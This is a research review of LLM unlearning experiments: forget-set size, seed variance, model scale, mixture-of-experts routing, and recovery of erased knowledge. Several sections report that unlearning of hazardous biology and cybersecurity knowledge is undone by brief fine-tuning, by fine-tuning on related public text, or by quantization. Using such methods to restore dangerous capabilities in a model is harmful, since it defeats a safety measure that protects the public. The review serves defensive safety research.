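| RMU, biology | 30.5 | 28.0 ± 1.8 | 57.5 | 56.7 ± 0.4 |
| NPO, biology | 25.9 | 27.5 ± 1.2 | 52.2 | 54.1 ± 0.6 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 26.4 | 26.7 ± 0.8 | 57.9 | 57.9 ± 0.1 |
| NPO, cybersecurity | 31.8 | 32.8 ± 4.2 | 56.8 | 57.2 ± 0.4 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 64.7% on biology, 44.5% on cybersecurity and 58.5% on MMLU. The small forget set worked about as well as the full one. Compared with choosing the texts at random, three more elaborate methods brought little or no improvement.

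The small set worked only with many more epochs. RMU normally goes through the 600 texts once. Pal and colleagues ran it for 20 epochs on 30 texts, so the model still processed 600 texts, counting repeats. With six texts, or 1% of the set, RMU needed more than 70 epochs to reach comparable forgetting.

They found a similar effect on MUSE, using Llama-2-7B for News and ICLM-7B for Books. NPO needed even less total training there, since its 5 to 12 epochs on the reduced sets amount to less than one pass through the full set. All three models have about seven billion weights, so the result may not hold at other sizes.

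Pal and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the words most closely related to the forget topic. Running RMU for 300 epochs on those words alone produced most of the forgetting on WMDP-Bio. When they mixed the weights of models unlearned with the small and full sets, forgetting stayed nearly constant whatever the mix, so the two kinds of training had probably led to similar solutions.

These results show that an epoch count is almost meaningless without the size of the forget set. The source collection for WMDP contains about 25,000 articles, and the standard RMU set-up uses the first 600. A re-run that used the whole collection for one epoch would train on more than 40 times as many articles. A re-run that used 30 articles for one epoch would do a twentieth of the usual training and would probably look like a failed replication. Readers can compare runs only if papers report the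 number of updates and the batch size as well as the epochs.

### How much seeds matter

A random seed sets the random parts of a run, such as the order of the training texts. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues repeated every TOFU run with five seeds on two sizes of Llama-3.2. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of three quantities: utility, 1 minus the average probability of the forgotten answers, and 1 minus the overlap in wording with those answers. The table gives the mean and standard deviation.

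| Method | 1B model, 5% | 1B model, 10% | 3B model, 5% | 3B model, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.614 ± 0.01 | 0.617 ± 0.00 | 0.653 ± 0.003 | 0.662 ± 0.005 |
| NPO | 0.603 ± 0.01 | 0.590 ± 0.02 | 0.640 ± 0.003 | 0.640 ± 0.015 |
| RMU | 0.583 ± 0.00 | 0.691 ± 0.01 | 0.483 ± 0.002 | 0.591 ± 0.004 |
| SimNPO | 0.248 ± 0.00 | 0.255 ± 0.00 | 0.175 ± 0.004 | 0.191 ± 0.003 |
| BLURNPO | 0.541 ± 0.04 | 0.154 ± 0.20 | 0.412 ± 0.075 | 0.502 ± 0.099 |
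| PDU | 0.740 ± 0.01 | 0.797 ± 0.00 | 0.843 ± 0.002 | 0.857 ± 0.003 |
| BLADE | 0.800 ± 0.00 | 0.803 ± 0.00 | 0.842 ± 0.005 | 0.836 ± 0.006 |

BLADE, the researchers' own method, alternates between repairing the model on the retain set and taking a small forgetting step. PDU also caps the damage to performance on the retain set, and BLURNPO combines NPO with a procedure for resolving conflicts between forgetting and retaining.

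For most methods, changing the random seed changed the score by about 0.01 or less, far less than the gap between RMU and SimNPO. But on the 1B model's 5% split, GradDiff led NPO by 0.011, and both had a standard deviation of about 0.01. If the scores are normally distributed, NPO would score higher in about one in five comparisons that used a single run of each method. BLADE and PDU were also practically tied on the 3B model's 5% split.

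BLURNPO was much less stable. On the 10% split with the 1B model, the standard deviation of its score was larger than the mean. Since the score cannot be negative, BLURNPO must have scored near zero with some seeds and much higher with at least one other. A paper reporting only one run could have made it look useless or reasonably good.

A comparison can be unfair even when results vary little between seeds. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues chose settings for BLADE, PDU and BLURNPO separately on each benchmark, but used a single set of defaults for the other methods. Five seeds therefore gave a precise estimate of how SimNPO performs with settings that barely make it forget. RMU used layer 7 and a coefficient of 2 on both models, and its score on the 5% split was 0.10 lower on the larger one, about ten times the usual variation between seeds. Methods also score higher for forgetting more than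 a retrained model would. The retrained 1B reference scored 0.677 on the 10% split, well below BLADE and PDU.

Chance can matter more on other benchmarks. When Pal and colleagues ran NPO with 30 cybersecurity texts, WMDP accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.2 points across runs, though some of that variation came from drawing different texts each time.

Wang and colleagues also tested NPO with β = 0.5 and λ = 1 twice, once in their search over β and again in their search over λ. On the 5% split with Llama-2-7B, its extraction strength was 0.50 the first time and 0.61 the second, with almost the same retain score. They don't explain the difference, which could come from chance or from an unrecorded change. This 0.11 difference is too small to account for GA's lead over NPO at λ = 10, where GA scored 0.10 and NPO scored 0.48. But it is about seven times the 0.015 gap between the two methods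 at the settings Wang and colleagues finally chose.

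## Does unlearning work differently on larger or mixture-of-experts models?

Model size seems to affect what unlearning leaves intact more than how well the model stops answering questions about the forget set. In studies that compared several sizes within one family, larger models stopped answering about as well as smaller ones and usually kept more of their other abilities. In one of these studies, however, larger models also kept more of the supposedly forgotten facts in a different form. Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, raise a separate problem because unlearning can change which part handles a text without removing the knowledge from the original part.

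### Larger models kept the facts in another form

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained four GPT-2 models from scratch, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million weights. The training data contained biographies of 10,000 invented people, with details such as birthday, university and employer, plus questions and answers about half of them. About a sixth of the people, all from the other half, appeared ten times as often as the rest, in differently worded biographies. The trained models completed the biographies almost perfectly. They also scored around 80% on questions about people who appeared only in biographies, so they had learned to extract facts from running text.

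Krishnan and colleagues then made the models forget one detail at a time, such as the employer, for either the frequent or the rare group. The forget set contained only questions and answers, not the biographies, so they could test forgetting both by asking for the employer and by having the model continue a biography that stopped just before the employer's name.

On the 20-million-weight model, gradient ascent (GA) brought the question score below 20% for both groups. The biography score ended about 20 points higher for the frequent people than for the rare ones, so the model had kept more about people who appeared more often in its training data. For people outside the forget and retain sets, the model's ability to answer questions fell by about 25%, but its ability to complete biographies fell by only 10%.

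The gap between the two tests widened with model size, because larger models suppressed the answers more effectively but kept more of the same facts in biography form. Frequent facts were harder to remove at every size. SimNPO showed both trends too. Training the models to answer "I don't know" barely affected the biographies, whose scores never fell below 98%.

Krishnan and colleagues plot the size trend but give no table of values, and they didn't use the same training settings for every size. The two smaller models used a learning rate of 0.0002 and a retain weight of 20, and the two larger ones used 0.00008 and 25. A lower learning rate and a heavier retain weight both tend to change a model less, which could protect the biographies regardless of size. Comparing only the two smaller models (20 and 50 million parameters) or only the two larger ones (124 and 210 million) avoids this problem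 but covers a much narrower range of sizes.

The effect of frequency has better support, because Krishnan and colleagues also found it in OLMo-7B, a model with public training data. They counted how often the two parts of each fact occurred close together in that data, which was about 18 million times for Paris and France and about 44,000 times for Oranjestad and Aruba. For the same loss of utility, the model's scores on written answers usually fell less for frequent facts than for rare ones. Where scores for frequent facts did fall, the model still scored 99% or more on recognizing the correct answer as true. This experiment used only one size of OLMo, so it can't confirm the size trend.

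### Forget scores stayed level on Qwen2.5

In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) tested SimNPO and their own method, MASC, on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, using TOFU's 10% forget set. MASC lowers the score of each token to be forgotten until it is no longer far above the scores of the model's best alternatives. It stops once this is true at enough positions in the forget set.

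They fitted a power law to each measure:

score = C × N^a

where N is the number of weights in billions. An exponent a of zero means that the score doesn't change with size. When the models first learned the invented authors, overlap with the correct answers rose with an exponent of 0.269 on the original questions and 0.111 on reworded ones. According to these fits, going from 0.5 to 7 billion weights roughly doubled the first score and raised the second by about a third.

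The next table shows the fits after unlearning. The last two columns are calculated from the published constants.

| Method | Measure | Exponent | Fit at 0.5B | Fit at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | Overlap, original questions | −0.004 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SimNPO | Overlap, reworded questions | 0.019 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| SimNPO | Utility | 0.149 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| MASC | Overlap, original questions | 0.018 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
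| MASC | Overlap, reworded questions | −0.041 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| MASC | Utility | 0.157 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The forget scores hardly changed with size, even though the larger models had memorized more to begin with. The power laws fit these scores poorly, with R² between 0.34 and 0.45, but R² measures how much better a curve fits than a flat line, so it tends to be low when the trend is nearly flat. Di Gennaro and colleagues describe the forget scores as stable and claim no scaling law for them. MASC's stopping rule may by itself make forgetting similar across sizes, but SimNPO has no such rule and showed the same pattern.

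Utility after unlearning clearly rises with model size (R² of 0.96 or more), but this doesn't prove that unlearning does less harm to larger models, because they usually have higher utility before unlearning too. The loss in utility is a better measure. By that measure, GA did much less harm to the largest GPT-Neo model than to the smallest in the experiments by Jang and colleagues.

With fixed settings, the effect of model size can also depend on the method. In the TOFU runs by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, GradDiff and NPO scored higher on the larger Llama-3.2 model than on the smaller one, but RMU scored lower.

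### How both results can be true

In their most similar tests, both studies found that unlearning suppressed direct answers at every model size. They seem to conflict only because Krishnan and colleagues also tested the same facts in a form that the forget set did not contain. Di Gennaro and colleagues reworded TOFU's questions but kept the question format, so a larger Qwen model might have passed their test and still completed a biography of a forgotten author.

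The models also learned the facts in different ways. The GPT-2 models learned about each person from biographies and then had to forget the answers to questions, so the knowledge from the biographies could survive. On TOFU, the models learned about the authors from question-answer pairs and unlearned the same pairs. Knowledge from original training is more like the GPT-2 case, so the Qwen result is only weak evidence that size makes no difference to removing it.

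Overlap scores near 0.4 may also be too coarse to reveal leftover knowledge. In the same study, a Llama-2-7B model that had never seen the forgotten authors scored 0.40 because of shared wording. Most scores for the unlearned Qwen models are at or slightly below that level. Two models could both score 0.38 and still differ in how much they know about the authors. Di Gennaro and colleagues do not report results at each size for a model retrained without those authors, which would show what score to expect from a model of that size that had never seen them.

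The size ranges don't overlap either. The largest GPT-2 model has less than half as many weights as the smallest Qwen model. A study could settle whether the gap keeps growing by covering one family from a few hundred million to tens of billions of weights, tuning separately at each size and using several forms of test.

### Why evidence on large models is thin

Memory is the main obstacle. Training has to store the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes for a 70-billion-weight model. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves almost no room for the intermediate results of processing text.

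In *UCD*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025) could not run NPO or GradDiff on Llama-2-70B with such a server. They write in the introduction that all earlier methods are infeasible at that size, but according to their list of memory requirements, GA fits on the eight chips. NPO normally keeps a second, frozen copy of the model for reference probabilities, which adds about 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. GradDiff has no second copy but must process retained text as well as forget text.

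These limits depend partly on implementation. The reference probabilities in NPO's loss never change, so a program could compute them once, save them and delete the frozen copy. SimNPO needs no reference model. Training small LoRA adapters on compressed weights saves far more memory. Ataee and Triantafillou did this to run Qwen3-32B, but still lacked the computing budget to test it on all their benchmarks. Suriyakumar and colleagues observe that most studies use models such as Llama-2-7B because most academic laboratories can afford them.

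They ran the older methods on Llama-2-13B and believed they were the first to test existing methods on a model larger than 7B. Li and colleagues had already unlearned Yi-34B and Mixtral, so the claim could be true at most for TOFU and MUSE. On MUSE-News, the 13B model scored zero on questions about both the forget set and the retain set after unlearning with GA or GradDiff. In the original MUSE tests on a 7B model, GradDiff had kept about half of the retrained model's utility. NPO with retain training scored 34.3 on utility on the 13B model, which was 74% of the retrained model's 46.2 and the same share as on the 7B model. But the 13B model forgot much more, scoring 28.8 on the forget questions compared with 54.6 for the 7B model. The two studies trained their models separately, so size may not be the cause.

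The 13B results on TOFU are harder to use because the baseline model had apparently learned little about the authors it was supposed to remember. Its overlap with the correct answers about them was only 0.41, whereas Di Gennaro and colleagues' Llama-2-7B reached 0.98 both before unlearning and after retraining.

NPO without a retain term was also unstable there. After the model unlearned the 5% set, its overlap score on general facts averaged 0.73 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.46. Since no score can exceed 1, one run must have scored about 0.2 and the other two close to 1.

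### What the largest runs can show

The table lists runs on four models with at least 32 billion weights. It includes Mixtral because that model has about 47 billion in total, although it uses only about 13 billion for each token.

| Model | Study | Outcome | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B-Chat | Li and colleagues | RMU brought WMDP scores close to chance | No run on a smaller Yi model with the same method |
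| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | Li and colleagues | RMU worked, but less completely than on Yi | Accuracy does not reveal changes in routing |
| Qwen3-32B | Ataee and Triantafillou | RMU had almost no effect | New family, compressed weights and no separate tuning |
| Llama-2-70B | Suriyakumar and colleagues | NPO and GradDiff ran out of memory | The successful method does not change the model's weights |

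The Yi result shows that RMU can work on a model of that size, so size alone can't explain RMU's failure on Qwen3-32B. To separate size from the other differences listed in the table, a researcher would need to run RMU on smaller Qwen3 models as well, search for a new coefficient on each model, including the 32B one, and repeat at least one run without compression. If RMU worked on the small models but failed on the large one even after this search, size would become a likely cause.

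On Llama-2-70B, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested only their own method, UCD, in full. UCD fine-tunes one small model on the forget set and another on the retain set, then uses the difference between them to correct the large model as it writes:

adjusted log-probability = log P − α × (log A_forget − log A_retain)

P is the large model's probability for a token, and the two A terms are the small models' probabilities. If the forget-set model gives a token a much higher probability than the retain-set model does, the large model becomes less likely to produce it. On TOFU's 10% set, UCD came close to the retrained model on forgetting and had higher utility, about 62% against 45%.

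This is a filter on the output rather than unlearning as defined here, because the 70B model's weights still contain everything. Anyone with the weights could leave the filter out. The utility comparison is also doubtful. The retrained 70B model scored only 45%, while the retrained Llama-2-7B in Di Gennaro and colleagues' experiments scored 61%, so the 70B model was probably trained poorly.

### When unlearning changes the routing

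In an ordinary language model, every token passes through the same feed-forward block in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces many of these blocks with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. Mixtral has eight experts in each layer and uses two for each token. For a token with activation x, the router computes one score per expert,

scores = W × x

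and sends the token to the experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is a weighted average of what those experts produce. The model can therefore store far more than it has to compute for any one token.

Unlearning can therefore lower the forget score without removing the knowledge. Suppose that, in one layer, expert 3 holds most of a model's knowledge about viruses, and the router sends text about viruses there. Training can lower the score by changing expert 3, or by changing the router weights W so that the text goes to expert 5, which holds little of that knowledge. In the second case, the virus knowledge is still in expert 3, and restoring the old routing may recover it. The change to W can also send harmless text to unsuitable experts, which damages utility without removing any virus knowledge.

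Freezing the router doesn't fully prevent this, because the scores depend on x as well as W, and x depends on all the earlier layers. RMU, for example, pushes every token of forget text towards nearly the same activation, so later routers receive nearly the same input for all of those tokens and are likely to choose the same few experts. RMU's retain loss should protect the routing of ordinary text if the retain set resembles the text people later use.

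*SEUF* (Zhuang et al., 2024) proposes confining unlearning to a single expert and penalizing the router's weights to keep routing stable. *GRIP* (2026) proposes a competing method and compares it with *SEUF*, using RMU on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, which uses about 2.7 billion weights for each token. *GRIP*'s measure of routing stability is higher when the router's choices change less.

| Version of RMU | Accuracy on forget questions | Routing stability |
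|---|---|---|
| No constraint on the router | Not listed here | 0.35 |
| With *SEUF* | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| With *GRIP* | 0.25 to 0.27 | Up to 0.94 |

Ordinary RMU disrupted the routing badly. With *SEUF*, the routing stayed much closer to the original, and accuracy on the forget questions was still 0.25, no better than guessing. RMU can therefore produce a low forget score without large routing changes. The result is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, since RMU can also get a low score by scrambling activations.

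A penalty discourages changes to the router but doesn't prevent them. *GRIP* instead restricts the router's updates with a null-space projection. If training changes W by ΔW, the scores for an input x change by ΔW × x. For a chosen set of inputs, the projection removes every part of ΔW that would make this product nonzero, so their scores stay the same. That guarantee covers only the inputs used to build the projection, and it weakens if unlearning in earlier layers changes x. The comparison also comes from the inventors of one of the two methods and covers one fairly small model. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) proposes another method that accounts for routing.

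*GRIP* also describes a direct test for hidden knowledge that forces the unlearned model to use the experts the original router would have chosen. If the forgotten answers return, unlearning had mostly sent the text to different experts. If they don't, the experts or the activations that reach them must have changed as well. The test would also make RMU's original Mixtral result easier to interpret. Mixtral kept more of its hazardous knowledge than Yi-34B did, but the two models also differ in family and settings, so the accuracy scores alone can't show whether the experts caused the difference. Li and colleagues released the unlearned Mixtral checkpoint, so other researchers could run the test without repeating the unlearning.

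## How quickly does the forgotten knowledge return after further training?

The forgotten knowledge usually returns within a few dozen training steps. Ataee and Triantafillou fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 50 documents, and the models regained about 95% or more of the accuracy that RMU, Adaptive RMU, NPO and SimNPO had removed. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2024) restored most of an RMU model's hazardous capability with ten examples. For the LLM GAT checkpoints that Che and colleagues (2025) produced, 16 steps or fewer were enough for the knowledge to return.

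In a relearning test, any forgotten facts that return must have survived in the weights if the new training text didn't contain them. Otherwise, the model may simply have learned them again.

### Fine-tuning on forget-set text

The easiest way to restore the forgotten knowledge is to train the model again on some of the same material, and Li and colleagues' own test showed that RMU doesn't prevent this.

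Ataee and Triantafillou ran the broadest comparison. They used the same relearning test for eleven of their twelve methods on all four models. After unlearning, they trained each model for five passes over 50 documents from the forget set. At four documents per update, this took roughly 65 updates, compared with 500 for unlearning. They then retested the models on the full set of WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions.

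The table averages the two subjects. The second and third columns are in percentage points, and the recovered fractions follow from the published accuracies.

| Method | Lost, Llama-3.1-8B | Regained, Llama-3.1-8B | Recovered fraction, Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 27.6 | 27.4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive RMU | 30.8 | 30.2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | Lost only 1.3 points |
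| NPO | 16.8 | 15.9 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| SimNPO | 18.3 | 17.3 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| DPO | 5.3 | 5.9 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| GradDiff | 31.4 | 0.2 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| GA | 31.4 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Relearning almost completely reversed RMU's forgetting on all three models. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU had lowered biology accuracy from 69.8% to 32.9%, and relearning raised it to 69.4%. General accuracy hardly changed (64.7% to 64.6%), so the rise was specific to the forgotten subjects.

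Measured by the fraction of lost knowledge that returned, all five methods from RMU to DPO lost nearly all of their effect on Llama-3.1-8B. RMU and Adaptive RMU look much less durable than DPO in percentage points, mainly because they had removed more. NPO on Zephyr held up best among these methods, but the model still regained 72% of what it had lost.

In TRIAGE, Ataee and Triantafillou measured how much unlearning changed a model's sensitivity to forget text, which they call the forget shift. Among the eight Llama-3.1-8B models that had not collapsed, a larger forget shift went with more points regained after further training (r = 0.76). But these models regained nearly all the points they had lost, so the correlation may mean only that larger shifts accompany more forgetting, not that they make the forgetting easier to reverse.

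The models are unlikely to have recovered so completely by learning the answers afresh from the 50 documents, since the test has 1,273 biology and 1,987 cybersecurity questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, where ATU, RSV and Obliviate had caused almost no forgetting, relearning moved accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so the documents evidently added little to what the original model knew.

Relearning also restored harmless knowledge. RMU had lowered accuracy to 60% on adjacent biology questions and 50% on adjacent computer security questions. After relearning, the scores returned to their original levels of 77.5% and 75%. Each score comes from only 40 questions, but the rises of 7 and 10 correct answers suggest that RMU had blocked access to knowledge of both the forget topic and related subjects, and that fine-tuning removed the block.

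Most methods had not lowered Qwen3-32B's WMDP accuracy, so there was little for further training to recover. The exception was Adaptive RMU, which lowered accuracy by 5.3 points before further training raised it by 6.0. The tiny changes for RMU, NPO and the other methods on this model are not evidence of durable forgetting.

### When a collapsed model seems to resist

GA, GradDiff and LoKU+FILA regained the least forgotten knowledge on Llama-3.1-8B, at most 1.2 points (LoKU+FILA), but these models had already collapsed. Their general accuracy was between 24% and 27% before relearning and still below 29% afterwards, so the low recovery is weak evidence that the unlearning was durable.

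Apparent resistance to relearning can be misleading, as with GA on Zephyr-7B. Relearning raised the model's accuracy on the forget questions from 24.5% to about 41%, but it also raised general accuracy from 26.3% to 54.5%, compared with 60.4% before unlearning. Ataee and Triantafillou conclude that relearning had partly repaired a broken model rather than restored the targeted knowledge.

Fifty documents on biology and cybersecurity can't have taught the model history, law and the dozens of other subjects in MMLU, so most of the knowledge behind the rise in general accuracy must have survived the collapse in a form the model couldn't use. Some hazardous knowledge may have survived in the same way, so a collapse is weak evidence of erasure even when every score is at chance.

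The model regained 83% of its lost general accuracy but only 55% of its lost accuracy on the forget questions. GA may have done extra damage to the targeted subjects, or those subjects may have needed more training. Ataee and Triantafillou used a single, fairly mild relearning budget and expect a stronger one to recover more from every model. Their failure to restore the GA-unlearned Llama-3.1-8B therefore applies only to that budget.

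### Fine-tuning on some facts and testing others

A stricter test keeps the new training material separate from the test questions. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a design from Deeb and Roger that splits the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible. They applied unlearning to Llama-3.1-8B for both parts, fine-tuned the model on the larger part (80%), and tested it on the other 20%.

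They used filtered versions of the two WMDP subjects and questions about the dates of twentieth-century events. The table gives the results for RMU as percent accuracy.

| Forget set | Before unlearning | After RMU | After relearning | Recovered fraction | MMLU after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 0.90 | 52.8 |
| WMDP-Bio | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 0.62 | 45.5 |
| Event dates | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 0.88 | 56.8 |

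The event dates are the clearest case. Training on some of the dates brought back most of the others. Because the date of one event seldom reveals the date of an unrelated one, the recovered dates were probably still in the weights.

These figures need some caution because this version of RMU did far more general damage than most. MMLU started at 65.1% and fell by between 8 and 20 points, whereas RMU lowered it by about two points on the same model in Ataee and Triantafillou's experiments. Some of the recovery may therefore be repair of this general damage, as with GA on Zephyr. But MMLU fell most in the biology row, where the recovered fraction was smallest, so repair alone doesn't explain the differences between the three rows.

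The biology fraction is also well below the 0.99 that RMU reached in Ataee and Triantafillou's test. Their 50 documents were not chosen to exclude the tested facts, so some of the recovery could have been ordinary learning. But the two studies also ran RMU differently and gave the models different amounts of new training, so comparing the fractions can't isolate the effect of the held-out facts.

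### Fine-tuning on related public text

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu et al., 2025) tested whether an attacker without the forget set could recover the knowledge by fine-tuning on loosely related public text. After fine-tuning on public medical articles, an unlearned model again produced hazardous biological information. Fine-tuning on general encyclopedia text about Harry Potter likewise led a model to reproduce passages from the novels that it had supposedly forgotten.

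The second example is especially hard to explain as new learning, because a summary of a novel does not contain the novel's exact sentences. The model must have kept those sentences and needed only a little training on the subject to reproduce them.

Related text probably restores forgotten knowledge so well because RMU and NPO also make harmless text from the same fields much harder for the model to predict. Fine-tuning on such text therefore starts with a very large loss, and undoing the disruption from unlearning is probably the quickest way to reduce it. Since the model's knowledge of harmless and hazardous biology relies on many of the same weights, repairing one is likely to repair the other.

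A hospital that fine-tunes an unlearned model on ordinary medical papers could bring back hazardous knowledge without intending to. A filter that checks customers' training data for dangerous content would not flag those papers.

### Does unrelated text work too?

The evidence on unrelated text is less consistent. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, report that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore performance on WMDP. Fan and colleagues found that RMU and its relatives resist unrelated fine-tuning better than NPO does. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the second is only a comparison with NPO, but they suggest different conclusions about how safe an RMU model is in ordinary use.

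In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models only on the retain set, and accuracy on the forget set rose sharply. A model trained from the start without the forget set showed no such rise, so the unlearned models could not have learned the missing answers from the retain set alone. However, these experiments used image classifiers, and the forgotten images belonged to the same classes as the retained ones. In language-model unlearning, the retain set may have much less in common with the forget set.

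Several differences between experiments could explain the mixed results, including how closely the "unrelated" text resembles the forget set. Wikipedia articles and arithmetic problems could both count as unrelated to biological weapons, but Wikipedia includes plenty of biology and computing, while a set of arithmetic problems includes almost none.

Another factor is how much unlearning raised the model's loss on the text used for further training. RMU's retain loss protects Wikipedia text. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU left perplexity on such text unchanged, and NPO raised it by only about 10%. Fine-tuning on similar articles would therefore start with almost no loss caused by unlearning, so it should put little direct pressure on the model to restore anything. Fine-tuning on kinds of text that the retain set did not protect would put more pressure on it.

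Longer or more forceful fine-tuning can still undo the forgetting by accident. If training changes the few layers that RMU altered enough, they may stop sending forget text towards the random target. Huu-Tien and colleagues say a random target adds so much noise to the model's internal signal that it obscures the knowledge. If so, the knowledge becomes usable again when the noise stops, and the amount of training matters as much as its subject.

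A study could test these explanations by fine-tuning copies of one unlearned checkpoint on forget text, related text, retain-set text and arithmetic, with the same number of updates for each. It would also have to record MMLU throughout, because unrelated fine-tuning can raise WMDP scores by repairing general damage. Without such a comparison, a model's resistance to one unrelated dataset is weak evidence of its resistance to another.

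### Why the changes are so easy to undo

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation based on the geometry of activations. They collected activations from the feed-forward blocks of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and applied principal component analysis, which finds and ranks the directions along which the activations vary most. The first few directions, which they call dominant components, accounted for the great majority of the variation, and a long tail of minor components accounted for the rest.

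They then followed each direction through unlearning and relearning. Let h₀ be an activation in the original model, h₁ the same activation after unlearning and h₂ its value after relearning. For each direction v, they computed

recovery ratio = (h₁ − h₂)·v ÷ (h₁ − h₀)·v

The dot product with v measures the part of a change that lies along v. Suppose an activation measures 10 along v in the original model, 2 after unlearning and 9 after relearning. The ratio is (2 − 9)/(2 − 10), or 0.875, so relearning has undone seven eighths of the change that unlearning made along v.

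GA unlearning made changes mostly along the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. The smaller changes along minor components were more likely to remain. Xiao and colleagues report the same pattern for other unlearning losses.

They also derived it mathematically. In their simplified model, the squared change that unlearning makes along a direction is roughly proportional to σ², the variance of the activations along it. After T steps of relearning,

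recovery ratio ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where c is a positive constant. For example, if cσ²T has reached 3 for a dominant direction, the formula gives a recovery of 95%. A direction with a hundredth of the variance has recovered only 3% by then. Unlearning therefore makes its largest changes in exactly the directions that relearning restores first.

The intuition is that dominant directions carry features common to many texts. Relearning on any biology paper changes the model along these directions in the same way, so a few papers can correct how it treats all the others. Minor directions carry more of what is specific to a single text, and changes from different texts tend to cancel out. RMU may be an extreme case because it moves the model's representations of all hazardous text towards the same point, so a handful of examples could correct the shift for all of it.

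The derivation assumes that the network is approximately linear around its starting weights, which becomes less accurate as training moves the weights further. It also assumes that the relearning text has the same dominant directions as the forget set. That is reasonable for forget-set or related text but less so for unrelated text, which may be another reason the results for unrelated text are mixed.

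To test whether the dominant directions are the cause, Xiao and colleagues took an unlearning method designed to resist relearning and removed 32 directions from its loss on WMDP-Cyber. One version removed the 32 dominant directions (including the average activation), another removed the next 32 in rank, and a third removed 32 random ones.

| Directions removed from the loss | After unlearning | After relearning | Rise |
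|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 25.9 | 31.6 | 5.7 |
| Next in rank | 19.6 | 36.9 | 17.4 |
| Random | 19.9 | 37.6 | 17.7 |

Avoiding the dominant directions made the forgetting more durable, but the rises in accuracy exaggerate the benefit. Two of the versions started well below the 25% expected from guessing, and recovering to 25% doesn't show that knowledge returned. Measured from 25%, the rises are about 7, 12 and 13 points. On biology, where Xiao and colleagues removed eight directions, the versions ended closer together, at 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%. The dominant directions seem to explain part of the fragility, but probably not all of it.

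### Recovery without any training

Some forgotten knowledge returns when a developer merely compresses the model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit format allows only 16 values, so the program rounds each weight to the nearest one.

Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, argue that this rounding can erase the effect of unlearning. Suppose the nearest levels are 0.10 and 0.20, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.12 to 0.14. Both values round to 0.10, so the compressed weight is the same with or without unlearning. Retain terms and low learning rates make this more likely because they protect utility by keeping weight changes small.

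Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested quantization on newer models. They used questions about real-world facts and the Harry Potter novels, and counted only those that each model had stopped answering correctly after unlearning. The table gives the percentage of these that the quantized model answered correctly. In each cell, the first figure is for direct questions and the second is for multi-hop questions, which require combining facts. A multi-hop question might ask on which continent a person held citizenship, without naming the country.

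| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 85.7 / 88.5 | 79.7 / 84.0 | 77.7 / 85.7 |
| NPO | 82.3 / 81.8 | 82.1 / 80.2 | 86.9 / 87.4 |
| RMU | 59.2 / 76.3 | 27.6 / 28.7 | 17.9 / 19.4 |

GA and NPO lost most of their effect on all three models, which span two families and a fourfold range of sizes. RMU kept much more of its effect on the Qwen models. This may be because RMU makes larger changes to fewer weights, and rounding is less likely to remove larger changes, but the table alone isn't enough to confirm this.

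The study's design somewhat inflates the recovery rates. Qian and colleagues looked only at questions the unlearned model got wrong, so any disturbance that changed some answers could only raise the score. Another of their tests gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It left the weights unchanged and sampled answers from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely words. On Llama, sampling recovered 42.4% of direct questions after GA and 49.2% after NPO, well below the rates for quantization. After RMU, it recovered 73.5%, compared with 59.2% for quantization. The quantization result for RMU is therefore poor evidence that rounding had reversed the weight changes, although it does suggest that the answers were still easy to recover.

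In the same study, Qian and colleagues report that RMU cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy on direct questions by about half, whereas RMU failed on that model in Ataee and Triantafillou's tests. The benchmarks differ, but Qian and colleagues' result makes it less likely that RMU can't affect a Qwen model of this size.

### Who would be able to do this?

Whether these results count against RMU depends partly on the threat being considered. An RMU author replied on the discussion site LessWrong that the original paper had addressed a different threat, in which customers fine-tune a model through a developer's interface, submitting training data but never receiving the weights. The developer could then run unlearning again after each customer's fine-tuning, before anyone uses the model.

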